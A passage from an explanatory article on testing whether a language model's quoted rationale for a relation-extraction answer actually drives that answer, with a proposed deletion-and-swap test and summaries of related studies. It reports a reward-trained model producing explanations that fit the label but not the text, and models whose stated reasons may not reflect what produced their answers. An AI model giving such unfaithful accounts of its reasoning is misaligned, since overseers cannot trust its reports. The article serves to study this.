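The 54% improvement that Guo and colleagues highlight is in the last row and is the largest of the four. But good explanations didn't reliably come with correct answers. For Phi-4 on NYT29, explanations scored 27 out of 30 for relations the trained model had missed and 22 for relations it had correctly found.

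One example that the paper presents as an improvement shows how the reward can produce a plausible explanation that the text doesn't fully support. In the sentence, Dworin "recalls with pride that the Cuban leader did not ignore the Jews", and the labelled relation between "Dworin" and "Cuban" is the person's origin. The untrained model summarised the sentence accurately but missed the relation. The model trained with Hit@Dict wrote only "Dworin is Cuban", which matches the label. The sentence may imply this, but "Cuban" describes the leader.

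The total reward is the score for the answer plus the score for the phrases, and it doesn't depend on whether the model used the phrases to reach the answer. A model that answers by recognising the names and also writes "founded" therefore gets the same reward as one that infers the relation from that word. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't investigate the internal causes of the model's answers.

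### A test for a quoted rationale

None of these studies tested whether a relation label depends on the words quoted for it, but their methods can be combined into a test. Suppose a model answers "founded by" for the SpaceX sentence and quotes "was founded by". The tester then gives it each of these inputs in a new session:

| Input | Purpose | Output if the answer depended on the quoted words |
|---|---|---|
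| SpaceX was founded in 2002 by Elon Musk | Repeat without changes | founded by |
| SpaceX in 2002 Elon Musk | Delete the quoted words | no relation |
| SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk | Delete other words | founded by |
| Harlow Freight was founded in 2002 by Nadia Brandt | Swap the names | founded by, with the same quote |
| Harlow Freight in 2002 Nadia Brandt | Do both | no relation |

If the answer changes after the swap but not after the deletion, the model probably relied on the names. If it changes after neither, the last row shows whether the model needed the names or the relation words at all. A longer text may state the relation in more than one sentence, so the tester should keep asking for a new quote and deleting it until the model has no relation words left to quote.

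The new session matters because a model can otherwise repeat its earlier answer. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had seven models name the words behind an answer and change only those words to produce a different answer. They then asked each model to answer from the edited text, with and without the earlier conversation. On maths problems, most models reached the intended new answer in fewer than 10% of cases without the conversation, and considerably more often with it.

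Language models are trained to continue and complete text, so deleting the words between "SpaceX" and "Elon Musk" may lead the model to fill in "was founded by". The tester can reduce this risk by replacing the quoted words with a neutral phrase, such as "was discussed in 2002 by". *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) asks a model for the five most important words in an explanation, removes them and, as another precaution, lets the model reply "insufficient" the second time. The original prompt should offer that option too, or the new instruction, rather than the deletion, could change the answer.

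Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, shows why the control edits are necessary. Small open models chose between candidates with short profiles and named a fact that a rejected candidate's profile lacked, such as a date of death. Rastogi added the missing fact to that profile and asked again. As controls, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile, and added both sentences to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned.

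With three models and four candidates, the missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than the irrelevant sentence did. The difference wasn't significant with three other models, or with six candidates. Even the irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had named than in the other one, and this was the clearest result. A change near the quoted words may therefore alter a relation label whatever its content, so the control deletion should be near the quoted words and about the same length.

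Testers also need to check that their program extracts the model's answers correctly. In 17.1% of the responses Rastogi could check in his study, an early rule for extracting the model's choice returned the candidate the model had just rejected. The uncorrected rule would have produced six significant results instead of four. The same mistake is easy to make with relations, because a reply such as "the text does not say that SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk" contains both names and the relation label.
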